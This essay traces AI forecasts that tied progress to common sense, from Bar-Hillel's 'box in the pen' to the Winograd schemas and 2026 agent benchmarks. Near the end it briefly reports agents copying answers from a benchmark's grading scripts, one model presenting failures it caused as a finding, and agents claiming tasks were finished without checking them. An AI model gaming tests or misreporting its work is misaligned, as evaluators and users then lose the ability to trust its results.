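# Forecasts that AI would stall without common sense, understanding or reasoning, and how they fared

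## What such a forecast claims, and the ways it can fail

Since AI research began, people have predicted that machines would fail at some task, or that a whole line of research would stall, until machines gained a human ability they lacked, such as common sense, understanding or reasoning. Nobody can measure these abilities directly, so people can keep arguing over such a forecast even after the achievement that should have settled it.

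The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already collected simpler forecasts. People would grant that machines could do everything described so far, but name something no machine would ever do, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. They seldom gave reasons. Turing thought they were generalising, mostly without noticing, from the machines they had met, which were ugly and useless for anything but one narrow purpose, to all machines. He attributed many of these limits to small memories, since even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare until shortly before then. He also noticed that explaining how a machine might do one of these things helped little, because listeners then found the method too lowly to impress them.

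A forecast that AI will stall because it lacks a particular ability is better than a forecast of "never" with no reason attached, because evidence can support or undermine the reason, but it also has more parts that can be wrong.

### Three claims in one sentence

These forecasts take the form "machines will not do T until they have A", where T is an achievement and A is an ability such as common sense. The absence claim is that present machines lack A. The necessity claim is that T requires A. The route claim is that the current method of building machines cannot produce A, however much engineers develop it. Forecasters can leave the route claim unstated, but they need it, or something like it, to predict a long wait for T. If the current method is about to produce A, the other two claims give no reason to expect a long wait.

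Different evidence would refute each of the three claims. The absence claim is false if any existing machine has A. The necessity claim is false if a machine can do T without A. The route claim is false if A later appears in a machine of the kind in question, even one that differs from today's only in being larger. A list of blunders by today's best system supports the absence claim but is little evidence for or against the other two.

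Recent forecasts are usually about language models, the neural networks that learn to predict text and form the basis of today's chatbots. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on examples, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote by hand.

All of this requires a way to tell whether a machine has A. Operationalizing a vague term means replacing it with a procedure whose result observers can agree on. AI researchers mostly do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, which serves as a proxy for the ability. The Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, were a proxy for common sense. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) complained that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test. Programs had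 by then beaten the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Mitchell thought this did not show general language understanding, partly because many such tests let a program exploit statistical shortcuts, patterns in the data that lead to right answers without the skill.

The opposite mistake is to accept only T itself as a sign of A. The claim that T requires A then becomes true by definition, and no result could count against it, but the forecast is reduced to "T is a long way off", with no reason given for it.

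Once T arrives, or the forecaster's date does, matters can stand in one of four ways:

- T has arrived and A has not. The necessity claim is false, and the absence claim may still be true.
- A and T have both arrived, earlier than the forecaster expected. The necessity claim survives. The mistake lay in the route claim or the timetable.
- T has arrived and people dispute whether A came with it. The forecast has failed, but nobody can say which claim was at fault until the disputants agree on a test for A.
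- Neither has arrived. The forecast stands, though this is also what one would see if T were hard for some unrelated reason, so the necessity claim gains only a little support.

A machine could also gain A and still fail at T. That would not refute the forecast, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient.

### How much rests on the necessity claim

The chance that T arrives by some date splits into two branches, one in which A arrives by then and one in which it does not:

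P(T by date) = P(A) · P(T given A) + P(no A) · P(T given no A)

A has to have the same date as T. "Machines will have common sense one day" gives no value for P(A) because it lacks a date, such as "by 2035".

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives A a 0.1 chance of arriving by the date and T a 0.8 chance if A does arrive. If A is strictly necessary, T has no chance without it, and the formula gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.08. If T instead has a 0.3 chance without A, because a workaround might succeed, the result rises to 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35, even though the forecaster's estimate for A hasn't changed. Doubling the chance of A while keeping A strictly necessary would raise the result only to 0.16.

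So the forecast depends mostly on the claim that A is necessary, and the less likely A looks, the more it depends on that claim. A sceptic who argues that A is remote makes the case without A more probable, and in that case the argument about A doesn't support the forecast. In the example, more than three quarters of the 0.35 comes from that case.

### The box in the pen

Machine translation provides an early example with all the parts of such a forecast. The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organised the first conference on the subject in 1952, when by his own account he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and was spending three million dollars a year. Many of those workers believed a finished system was close.

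In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) told machine translation researchers to give up the goal of fully automatic, high-quality translation. He defined that goal clearly enough to test. "Fully automatic" meant that no human edited the text before or after translation. "High quality" meant the standard of an average qualified translator, who sometimes makes mistakes, and he said explicitly that he did not mean a "heavenly ideal of perfection".

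Bar-Hillel (1960) makes the argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a child, Little John, who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. He assumes that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Any competent reader picks the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same, except with an ad hoc rule that would fail on the next example. Readers know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Computers lacked this information, and no dictionary or program available at the time supplied it.

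He then argued against two ways a machine might get this knowledge. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring the missing facts with them. His colleagues usually replied that the machine could be given the facts. He said that would take a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical" because the facts people know have no end. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, but nobody had a serious scheme for making a machine do the same. He admitted that sentences like the one about the box might be rare, even absent from whole scientific articles, but as long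 as they sometimes turned up, the machine would still need a human editor.

The appendix applies this forecast to "the foreseeable future", but in the survey Bar-Hillel wrote of something close to a proof that the goal was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) made the claim most plainly in *The Future of Machine Translation*: the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He had allowed one possible exception in the 1960 survey, remarking in a passage about a group at MIT that only machines able to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", could ever translate well consistently. But he left learning machines out of his conclusions, and in 1962 he called speculation about them premature.

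The sentence was a less clear test than it seemed. In May 1959, Ellis read it to eight people without the surrounding story, and they thought it made no sense or asked what sort of pen was meant (*Human Translateability Test*, 1959). With the story, all eight said playpen. After further discussion, they agreed that a pig-pen was possible if John lived on a farm, and that the paragraph was not a fair test.

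Other researchers nonetheless took the criticism seriously. Oettinger (1963), who had worked on Russian translation at Harvard, called it too well known to need repeating and agreed with its main outlines. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text "in immediate prospect", and the US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, as Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in a study of past AI forecasts. Bar-Hillel's forecast was a good one for the next decade or two.

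Translation did improve later, through methods he had discounted. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, trace the sequence from hand-written rules to methods that reuse stored examples, then to statistics gathered from large collections of translated text, and finally to language models. The problem of the pen persisted through several of these changes. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Box is in the Pen*, a paper that dates from 2020, built a test of 1,200 items around Chinese sentences with an ambiguity that common sense resolves. Each item pairs a correct English translation with a tempting wrong one. The neural translation systems of the time chose correctly at most 60.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were consistent in at most 31% of cases. Language models that saw only the two English versions and scored which was more likely as text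 did better, and the best of them chose correctly 71.2% of the time. Training on plain text had already given them some information about how the world works. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation*, later confirmed that translation systems handle common sense better when they start from a network pretrained in this way.

By 2025 most entries in the general task of the main yearly translation contest used language models, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025). In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) say these models have reached unprecedented accuracy. They also ran the 1,200 items through twelve reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Longer reasoning made little difference. With one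 model, more effort raised the score on ambiguous words by 0.45 points out of 100 and lowered it by 0.78 on one kind of ambiguous sentence structure. These scores measure overall quality, so they don't show what share of the ambiguities the models got right.

The translator Michael Farrell tried Bar-Hillel's original passage in Italian in *You, human* (2024). Google Translate and DeepL both gave "recinto", an enclosure such as a sheep pen, while GPT-4, a general language model that newer ones have since overtaken, gave "penna", the writing tool. "Recinto" does not quite mean a playpen, but it correctly identifies the pen as an enclosure rather than a writing tool. Two ordinary commercial programs had therefore done what Bar-Hillel said no imaginable program would do, at least on his own example. Farrell is unmoved by this, pointing out, as Ellis's subjects had, that the passage is ambiguous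 even for people. He offers a harder case, the Italian title of *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, which is "Brian di Nazareth". GPT-4 failed on several attempts to translate a sentence containing it into English. Systems also made errors on easier material. In March 2023 the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested several of them for a running collection, *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (2023). He kept only sentences that at least one system got wrong, so the collection shows that such errors occurred but not how often.

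The three claims have therefore fared differently. Bar-Hillel's claim that machines lacked the knowledge was true when he made it. Even the colleagues who objected were proposing to add that knowledge, so they implicitly accepted that it was missing.

The ambitious part of Bar-Hillel's route claim failed. He was right that hand-written rules and dictionaries would not be enough, and that the words around "pen" do not settle its meaning by themselves. But he did not foresee that a machine might draw the missing information from an enormous quantity of *other* text, without anyone compiling an encyclopedia. He had named learning as the only way to solve the problem, yet assigned it no probability. In terms of the formula, he set P(A) close to zero because he left out the route by which A, or a working substitute for it, would come.

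The forecast, at least in its 1962 wording, failed along with the route claim. In 2020, He and colleagues cited results suggesting that machine translation was approaching the quality of professional work. A stricter test is whether machines now match an average qualified translator on every kind of text without an editor, and Farrell concludes that they do not.

The necessity claim is the hard one to score, because the result depends on what "world knowledge" means. If it means whatever information lets a system choose the enclosure over the writing tool, the claim survives, and systems gained that knowledge as their translations improved. Centrone and colleagues lean towards this reading, but they hold that the results call into question the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that translation needs a specifically human grasp of context only "from a purely behaviourist perspective", that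 is, judging by output alone. World knowledge could also mean inference from an acquaintance with real boxes and pens. Farrell denies that machines have this, so he can keep the necessity claim only by holding that their translations still fall short. Someone who accepts his denial but thinks the translations are good enough has to give the claim up. Bar-Hillel's texts don't settle which reading is right, because he said with some care what would count as a good translation but never said how to tell that a machine had the knowledge, apart from its getting the sentence right.

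## Common sense as the missing ability

Bar-Hillel complained that translation programs lacked particular facts, such as the usual size of a toy box. The computer scientist John McCarthy had already named the general ability "common sense" and defined it. He presented *Programs with Common Sense* at a symposium in England in November 1958 and published it the next year. In the paper, he wrote that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from what it knows and anything people tell it. Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas".

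McCarthy wanted to build such a program, called the advice taker. In a progress report at MIT, McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system that people could instruct with statements of fact as well as commands. In McCarthy's example, a traveller at a desk at home wants to get to the airport, and the car is at home too. From these facts and some general knowledge about walking and driving, the program should work out that the traveller ought to walk to the car and drive.

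### One term, several abilities

McCarthy's definition is about drawing conclusions. It sets no minimum for what the program knows beforehand, and "sufficiently wide" leaves open how many conclusions are enough. Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project in 1984, emphasized knowledge instead. For him, a machine with common sense would hold the millions of everyday facts that people never bother to write down. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who collected translation errors, are mostly concerned with reasoning about objects, space and other people, especially when information is incomplete. In ordinary speech, common sense often just means not making silly mistakes.

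A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. In a 2024 test that Marcus and Davis discuss, a language model had to write its responses to a file called "answer.docx". Language models of the time could say, when asked, that ".docx" marks a Microsoft Word document, but this one wrote plain text into the file and failed the task. It met Lenat's standard because it had the relevant fact, but it fell short of McCarthy's because it did not draw an immediate consequence from its instructions and something it already knew. The mistake was silly, but it involved no physical objects or other people, so it is poor evidence about the kind of reasoning that Marcus and Davis care about most.

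If "common sense" has its everyday meaning, a forecast that machines will not work well without it is nearly circular, because part of working well is not making silly mistakes.

### Cyc, a store of facts written by hand

In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. These programs often failed on unforeseen cases. Mitchell attributes these failures to a lack of common sense, arguing that the specialists relied on background knowledge without noticing it and so never put it into the rules.

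Lenat set out to write that knowledge down. In the mid-1980s he, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd argued that machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had all failed to scale up because they lacked a large base of real-world knowledge. In effect, they claimed that most of AI needed such a base. Bar-Hillel had called a universal encyclopedia chimerical, but Lenat thought that people could compile one, or at least enough of it.

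Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, then described a program that could learn for itself once it had a large enough store of facts. Staff would enter facts by hand until the program could understand ordinary text. After that it would learn mainly by reading, and once it had caught up with human knowledge it would make discoveries of its own. Lenat planned about ten years for the first stage, so the switch to reading would come in the mid-1990s.

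The switch did not happen on anything like the scale he planned. In 1995 Lenat reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms, and his company, Cycorp, kept adding more by hand for decades. Cyc had some specialised uses, but other AI systems did not come to depend on it.

Language models reversed Lenat's order by learning from text first, without a hand-built store of knowledge. Lenat may still have been right that understanding language takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, but he was wrong that people would have to supply it by hand before a machine could learn much from text.

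### What Davis and Marcus argued

In 2015 Davis and Marcus published a survey of the problem in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal. The cover showed a robot sawing at a tree limb from the wrong side. They argued that common sense was still a central unsolved problem decades after McCarthy, and that no existing technique would be adequate by itself. A solution would probably need new techniques as well as better ways to combine the old ones. They also called for more benchmarks, and researchers have since built many. (Programs went on to pass an older one, the Winograd schemas.)

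They went further in their 2019 book, *Rebooting AI*, arguing that "the only way out of this mess" was to build machines with common sense, cognitive models (internal models of how things work) and powerful tools for reasoning. Together these could produce deep understanding, which they called a prerequisite for machines that can "reliably anticipate and evaluate the consequences of their own actions". The survey had said that AI lacked common sense and cautiously suggested a way forward. The book added that deep understanding was necessary for trustworthy behaviour, but the passage gives neither a date nor a test for it.

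Marcus and Davis also doubted that physical simulation, like the engines that move objects in video games, would supply common sense, as some cognitive scientists hoped. They argued that simulation works well only when the task is to predict something, the physical model is accurate, accurate measurements are available and a precise prediction is useful. Everyday problems often don't meet all of these conditions. For example, a person can tell that a bag with a hole will probably leak without knowing the shape of the hole. Marcus and Davis were equally sceptical of video generators as a source of physical understanding.

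They mainly argued against the hope that common sense would emerge from training on enough text. In 2020 they tested GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and concluded that it had learned how words relate to one another but never inferred anything about the world from them. A few years later they granted that newer models no longer made the same mistakes, but Davis had found others. "Any one example can be fixed," they wrote, "but examples keep rolling in". One model confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing, and its answers implied that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth.

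They have a point, because developers can patch a published example without improving anything else. But the test never ends, because a determined critic will always find one more error in any system. People also make mistakes about pendulums. To settle whether a model has this kind of common sense, the two sides would have to agree on an error rate, measured on questions chosen without regard to whether a model had got them wrong.

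### The forecast about agents

In the essay, Marcus and Davis also made a testable forecast about agents, by which they meant AI systems that act in the world on a user's behalf, for example by operating websites or making calls. They predicted that agents "will not work well until major progress is made in common sense", and added that this progress "may require wholesale revisions in how AI is approached". They must have written the essay around the start of 2025, because they treated a paper from December 2024 as new and expected agents to be a major focus of 2025.

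The first part of the forecast is that agents need major progress in common sense to work well. The second part is about how to get there, and its "may" makes it hard to refute. The forecast treated AI's lack of common sense as established. It has no date, but it fails if agents come to work well without that progress.

Marcus and Davis's main evidence was a December 2024 paper by Xu, Song and colleagues. *TheAgentCompany* tested AI agents in a simulated software company with its own chat system, file storage, code repository and project tracker, where language models played the agents' colleagues. The 175 tasks included arranging a meeting room, screening résumés and filling in a tax form with help from the finance director. Programs checked each task at several points, and a task counted as complete only if the agent passed every check. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5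 Sonnet, completed 24%. Marcus and Davis remarked that an employee that bad would probably be fired at once. Xu and colleagues had not measured how people do on the same tasks, so the comparison with a human employee is a guess.

Marcus and Davis were more struck by the kinds of failure. Besides the Word file, there was an agent that asked a colleague whom it should meet next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Other agents could not get past a pop-up window. One could not find the right person in the chat system, so it gave another user that person's name.

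Some of these failures have explanations other than a lack of common sense. The agent that got stuck on the pop-up browsed the web through text. Xu and colleagues found that an agent that worked from images of the page had less trouble with pop-ups, though it got lost more often in complicated pages. They also found that agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial work, which most people would find easier. They suggest this is because developers had concentrated on programming, for which there is plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative records private. Marcus and Davis could instead cite it as expert skill without ordinary sense. In a September 2025 revision, when the best score was 30.3%, Xu and colleagues dropped "lack of common sense" from their list of common failures but kept the missed introduction and the renamed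 user.

### Whether agents now work well

The newest scores on the benchmark are about twice those of 2024. Mak, Suresh and colleagues ran 174 of the tasks in September 2026 for *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 50.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 47.7%, and both companies have since released stronger models. Part of the gain may come from repairs to the test, since Mak and colleagues fixed simulated coworkers who had missed messages or ended conversations too early.

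Their main experiment compared the same models with different tools. The scores above come from agents with a shell, a command line through which they could write and run any program. With only a fixed menu of 60 functions, such as sending a message or reading a file, the models scored 24.1% and 25.3%. Whatever common sense the models had was the same in both conditions, so a score of about 24% can reflect an agent's tools as much as its missing abilities.

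Agents now work well in the loose sense that people can sensibly hand them some of their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising calendars and testing software. This is a company's account of its own product, but outside evidence supports the same conclusion. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, the best agent passes 45.9%. Epoch AI, a research group, now partly automates its basic chart-making because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

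On this reading, whether the forecast failed depends on whether the models gained common sense in the meantime. If the newer models have much more of it, the ability and the outcome arrived together, as predicted. The suggestion about wholesale revisions would then look doubtful, because these agents are still built around language models, even if developers have added a good deal to them. If the models still lack common sense, then agents didn't need it to get this far. Marcus and Davis gave no measure of "major progress", so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which view is right.

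The essay better supports the strict reading. Marcus and Davis compared agents with employees and wrote that making agents work "reliably in the real world" would take common sense. A defender who asks for reliability in 2026 is therefore holding agents to the original standard.

By that standard the forecast still holds. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged AI work by the same criteria Epoch applies to its staff. They gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two newer models also fell short. The result slightly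 understates the models' ability, because Hong and colleagues had removed the basic chart task once a model could do it.

Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real projects worth $144,000 in total, and human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The Decoder, in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, reports that the share of projects where the agent did at least as well rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. The Center for AI Safety, in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, puts the latest figure at 15.8%. Progress has been fast, but agents still fall below the professional's standard on about five projects in six. Even much higher scores would not show that agents can do a whole job, because, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*,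 the tasks in such tests are better defined and more self-contained than most real work.

Agents are also inconsistent. In *KISS Sorcar* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 attempted each of 89 command-line tasks five times. It succeeded on 62.2% of attempts overall, but the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. The agent passed 39 tasks every time, failed 19 every time, and had mixed results on the other 31. Users can plan around tasks that an agent always fails, but when the results are unpredictable, somebody has to check the work. The team behind Princeton University's *HAL*, a public ranking of agents, has paused adding new models while it concentrates on measuring reliability.

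The strict reading leaves open whether missing common sense is what holds agents back, but some of the remaining failures are consistent with that explanation. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Designing the experiment took expert skill, but a sensible beginner might have asked whether the setup had caused the blank answers. On TheAgentCompany, Mak and colleagues found that agents with a shell failed most often by declaring a task complete without checking it, much like the 2024 agent that never went to meet its new colleague. *Evaluating frontier AI agents*, from Turing, a company that sells benchmarks and training data, also lists "common sense failure cases" among agents' errors. It describes agents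 that did the analysis correctly but skipped the messages and project updates they had been told to send.

Other observers see a change in the kind of mistake AI makes. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest model's weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and have become harder to describe. Fable 5.1 made this sort of mistake in graphic design when it produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though Epoch had given it many examples of the house style. In tasks from banking, consulting and law, Mak and colleagues found that agents left out requirements and misapplied professional rules, as new graduates also do. While preparing their tests, they had to block access to the benchmark's public grading scripts because agents were copying answers from them, which in an employee would be considered dishonesty rather than a lack of common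 sense.

Agents are also weak at searching. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), they worked either with a whole company's records or in a smaller environment built around the task. Once they had found the evidence they needed, they passed 84.2% of checks with the full records and 82.7% in the smaller environment. But with the full records they failed 175 checks because they never reached the evidence, compared with 63 in the smaller environment. Better search tools might close much of that gap. The forecast becomes nearly circular if common sense includes the persistence to keep looking, as Marcus and Davis could argue, because almost every way of doing a job badly would then count as a lack of common sense.

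## The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that was passed

Marcus and Davis gave no measure of common sense in their forecast about agents, but Davis had already spent years working on one. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a reading test for machines, the Winograd Schema Challenge, and Davis wrote most of its questions. Machines passed within a decade, but the designers then concluded that passing did not mean what they had said it would.

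### How a schema works

Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the first example. The best-known pair is Levesque's own:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy when the last word is "large" and the suitcase when the last word is "small". Readers get both right, usually without noticing the ambiguity. As with Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, the answer depends on facts about size and containers that aren't in the text.

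The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random and asks, for instance, "What is too large?", with the two nouns as the options. A guess is right half the time, and so is any rule that ignores the word that changes, including rules based on grammar or word order. For example, a program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun answers "the suitcase" to both versions, which is right for only one of them. Since the version is picked at random, the program's expected score is 50%.

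Pairing the sentences doesn't stop a program from using the changed word itself to guess the answer, so Levesque added further conditions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains them with examples. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant/carcinogenic" is not allowed, because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast or so slow is also not allowed, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Both versions also have to sound natural. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern wrote that, because of the twin sentences, clever tricks with word order or other features of words "will not work".

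Good schemas were hard to write. Davis produced about three an hour in the summer of 2010 and had to abandon many promising ones. One candidate, "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish/worthless", failed because people talk about foolish mistakes far more often than foolish books. The standard collection never reached 300 sentences, and it included some weak ones. Trichelair and colleagues later found that word association was enough to settle 37 of the 273 sentences that most researchers use. In one of them, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs but not trees.

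### From guessing to 90%

The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a program with close to human accuracy. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) puts human accuracy at 92–96%. The challenge ran as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016. Six programs attempted a qualifying set of 60 pronoun questions from published texts. Such questions were easier to collect than true schemas. The best program got 58% right. Most of the others had only the knowledge needed for examples the organisers had already published, and they did no better than chance on new questions. The prize ended in 2018 without a winner.

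By then scores had begun to rise. Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, give these results for the 273 sentences:

| Date | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best system in the contest, a neural network | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules plus web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Fourteen language models combined | 63.7% |
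| 2019 | GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on hidden nouns and pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on similar sentences | 90.1% |

Most later systems adapted a method introduced with the 2018 language models. A program replaces the pronoun with each noun in turn, which gives "because the trophy is too large" and "because the suitcase is too large". The language model then scores how probable each complete sentence is as a piece of text, and the program picks the likelier one. Nobody writes a rule about containers, so anything the model has learned about them comes from the text it was trained on.

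This method works despite the pairing because the probability of the whole sentence depends on every word, including the changed one. The condition about words that occur together should have ruled the method out, but the designers were thinking of simple counts, such as the number of search results for a phrase, and a neural network can pick up much subtler patterns.

BERT and RoBERTa learned language by filling in words that their trainers had hidden. For the May 2019 system, Vid Kocijan and others took 2.4 million Wikipedia examples in which a noun appears more than once, hid a repeat of the noun, and trained BERT to recover it. They then added a smaller set of pronoun questions. For the November system, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande, a new collection of about 40,000 schema-like sentences written by paid crowd workers. Google's T5 also scored 94.5%, within the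 human range, on a related set of schemas.

Programs that reasoned with explicit logic did much worse, mainly because they had trouble parsing the sentences and collecting the background knowledge. One of them solved 240 of 285 sentences when a person supplied the knowledge and a formal version of each sentence, but only 120 when it had to obtain these automatically. Language models avoided this problem without using hand-written facts like Lenat's.

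### Hofstadter's warning and the designers' verdict

Some researchers had expected programs to pass the test without understanding. On 5 February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis to say that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on the problem of understanding. Hofstadter liked Winograd's example but thought it was only one type of difficulty among thousands. He expected a prize to attract engineers to this narrow puzzle but not to lead anyone to work on the larger problem.

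Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Kocijan was a graduate student when the May 2019 system came out. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether passing the test would be enough to convince them that a program was intelligent. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that programs should have to explain their choices.

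Hofstadter was right that a program could pass without solving the larger problem, but only partly right about how. The narrowly tailored programs failed in 2016. The method that worked was predicting text, which researchers were developing for many other purposes, and GPT-2 scored 70.7% without any special training on pronouns. His description better fits the last step, in which RoBERTa reached 90.1% after training on tens of thousands of similar puzzles.

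In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Marcus, Morgenstern, Kocijan and Thomas Lukasiewicz explained what had gone wrong. They identified two assumptions behind the test: that a system that solved it would have a reasonable amount of commonsense knowledge and be able to reason with it, and that such a system could also behave intelligently in the broader way Turing had in mind. They concluded that "both turned out to be false".

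They drew four lessons from this:

- Researchers should be cautious with a proxy when there is a wide gap between the test and the ability it stands for.
- They should not assume that a machine must do a task in the way people do it. The designers had taken it for granted that nobody could work out the pronouns without common sense.
- A test should cover as much of its target as possible. Only one schema involved reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs, and hardly any touched on crafts or farming.
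- Tests that are easy to mark are often weak evidence. The designers had decided against asking for explanations because they had no clear way to grade them.

The second lesson withdraws a necessity claim. If machines can resolve the pronouns without common sense, then resolving them never required it.

### Was the verdict right?

The systems of 2019 largely passed the Winograd Schema Challenge. But in a 2020 review, Kocijan and colleagues pointed out that these systems had not shown that they could reliably answer simple questions about a story or an everyday situation. Elazar and colleagues found that scores dropped significantly once they tightened the scoring and corrected for flaws in the sentences and overlap with the training data.

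Still, the flaws don't fully explain the scores. A program that got all 37 of the easy sentences right and guessed the other 236 would average (37 + 118) / 273, or about 57%. RoBERTa got 246 right, including at least 209 of the harder ones. Memorisation doesn't fully explain the scores either, because T5 scored 94.5% on test sentences from a collection that Davis had not previously released. These systems had learned something about how trophies, roofs and people behave in sentences, even if they could use that knowledge for little else.

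The verdict is less secure for later models, partly because its standard is higher than that of the original assumption, which was that a passing system would have "a reasonable amount" of commonsense knowledge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* objects that there is little evidence that models can do commonsense reasoning "consistently well". A system could have a reasonable amount of common sense and still use it unevenly, as people do. The paper also grants that language models would quite likely solve schemas on subjects missing from the collection, which weakens the complaint about coverage.

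Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any large set of short questions of a single type could measure common sense. They suggested that a better test might ask a system to read a long document and answer open questions about it in its own words, or to carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Hardly any such tests existed. None of the 56 other text benchmarks for common sense that Davis had collected asked for free-form answers.

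AI agents now routinely follow instructions for new tasks, and the best ones finished about half of the tasks in the simulated software company. *WorkWorlds* is close to the proposal about long documents, and its agents did well once they had found the evidence. Agents still fail most harder tasks. In mid-2026, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, agents running Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 22.8% and 23.8% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and the best agent still fails more than half of the newer version. But most people could not do those professional assignments either, so failing them may have nothing to do with common sense.

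Instructions always leave things out. Somebody who asks an agent to book a meeting room doesn't add that the room should be free at the time of the meeting. An agent that completes half of its tasks is filling many such gaps correctly. By the designers' own test, then, the models of 2026 have a fair amount of common sense, and the systems that beat the Winograd schemas were an early stage of the same development. The 2022 paper expected less, calling the success on the trophy sentence "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards reliable reasoning about containers, but its demand for consistency still holds.

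### The tests that came next

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI systems now reach near-maximum scores within months on tests that were meant to last for years. Tests of common sense have lasted somewhat longer.

Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande as a harder successor to the schemas and a source of training data. Crowd workers wrote the sentences, then an algorithm trained many simple classifiers and repeatedly removed the sentences they solved easily. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande almost immediately. Developers were still using WinoGrande to evaluate new models in 2025, but *WinoWhat* (2025) gives a reason to distrust the scores. It reworded the sentences to put the missing word at the end, and every model it tested did worse in every category of common sense. Memorisation explained only part of the drop.

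HellaSwag, also from 2019, asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. People get about 95% right, and in 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4. *BrainBench* (March 2026) described the leading models as close to human performance on most established common-sense benchmarks.

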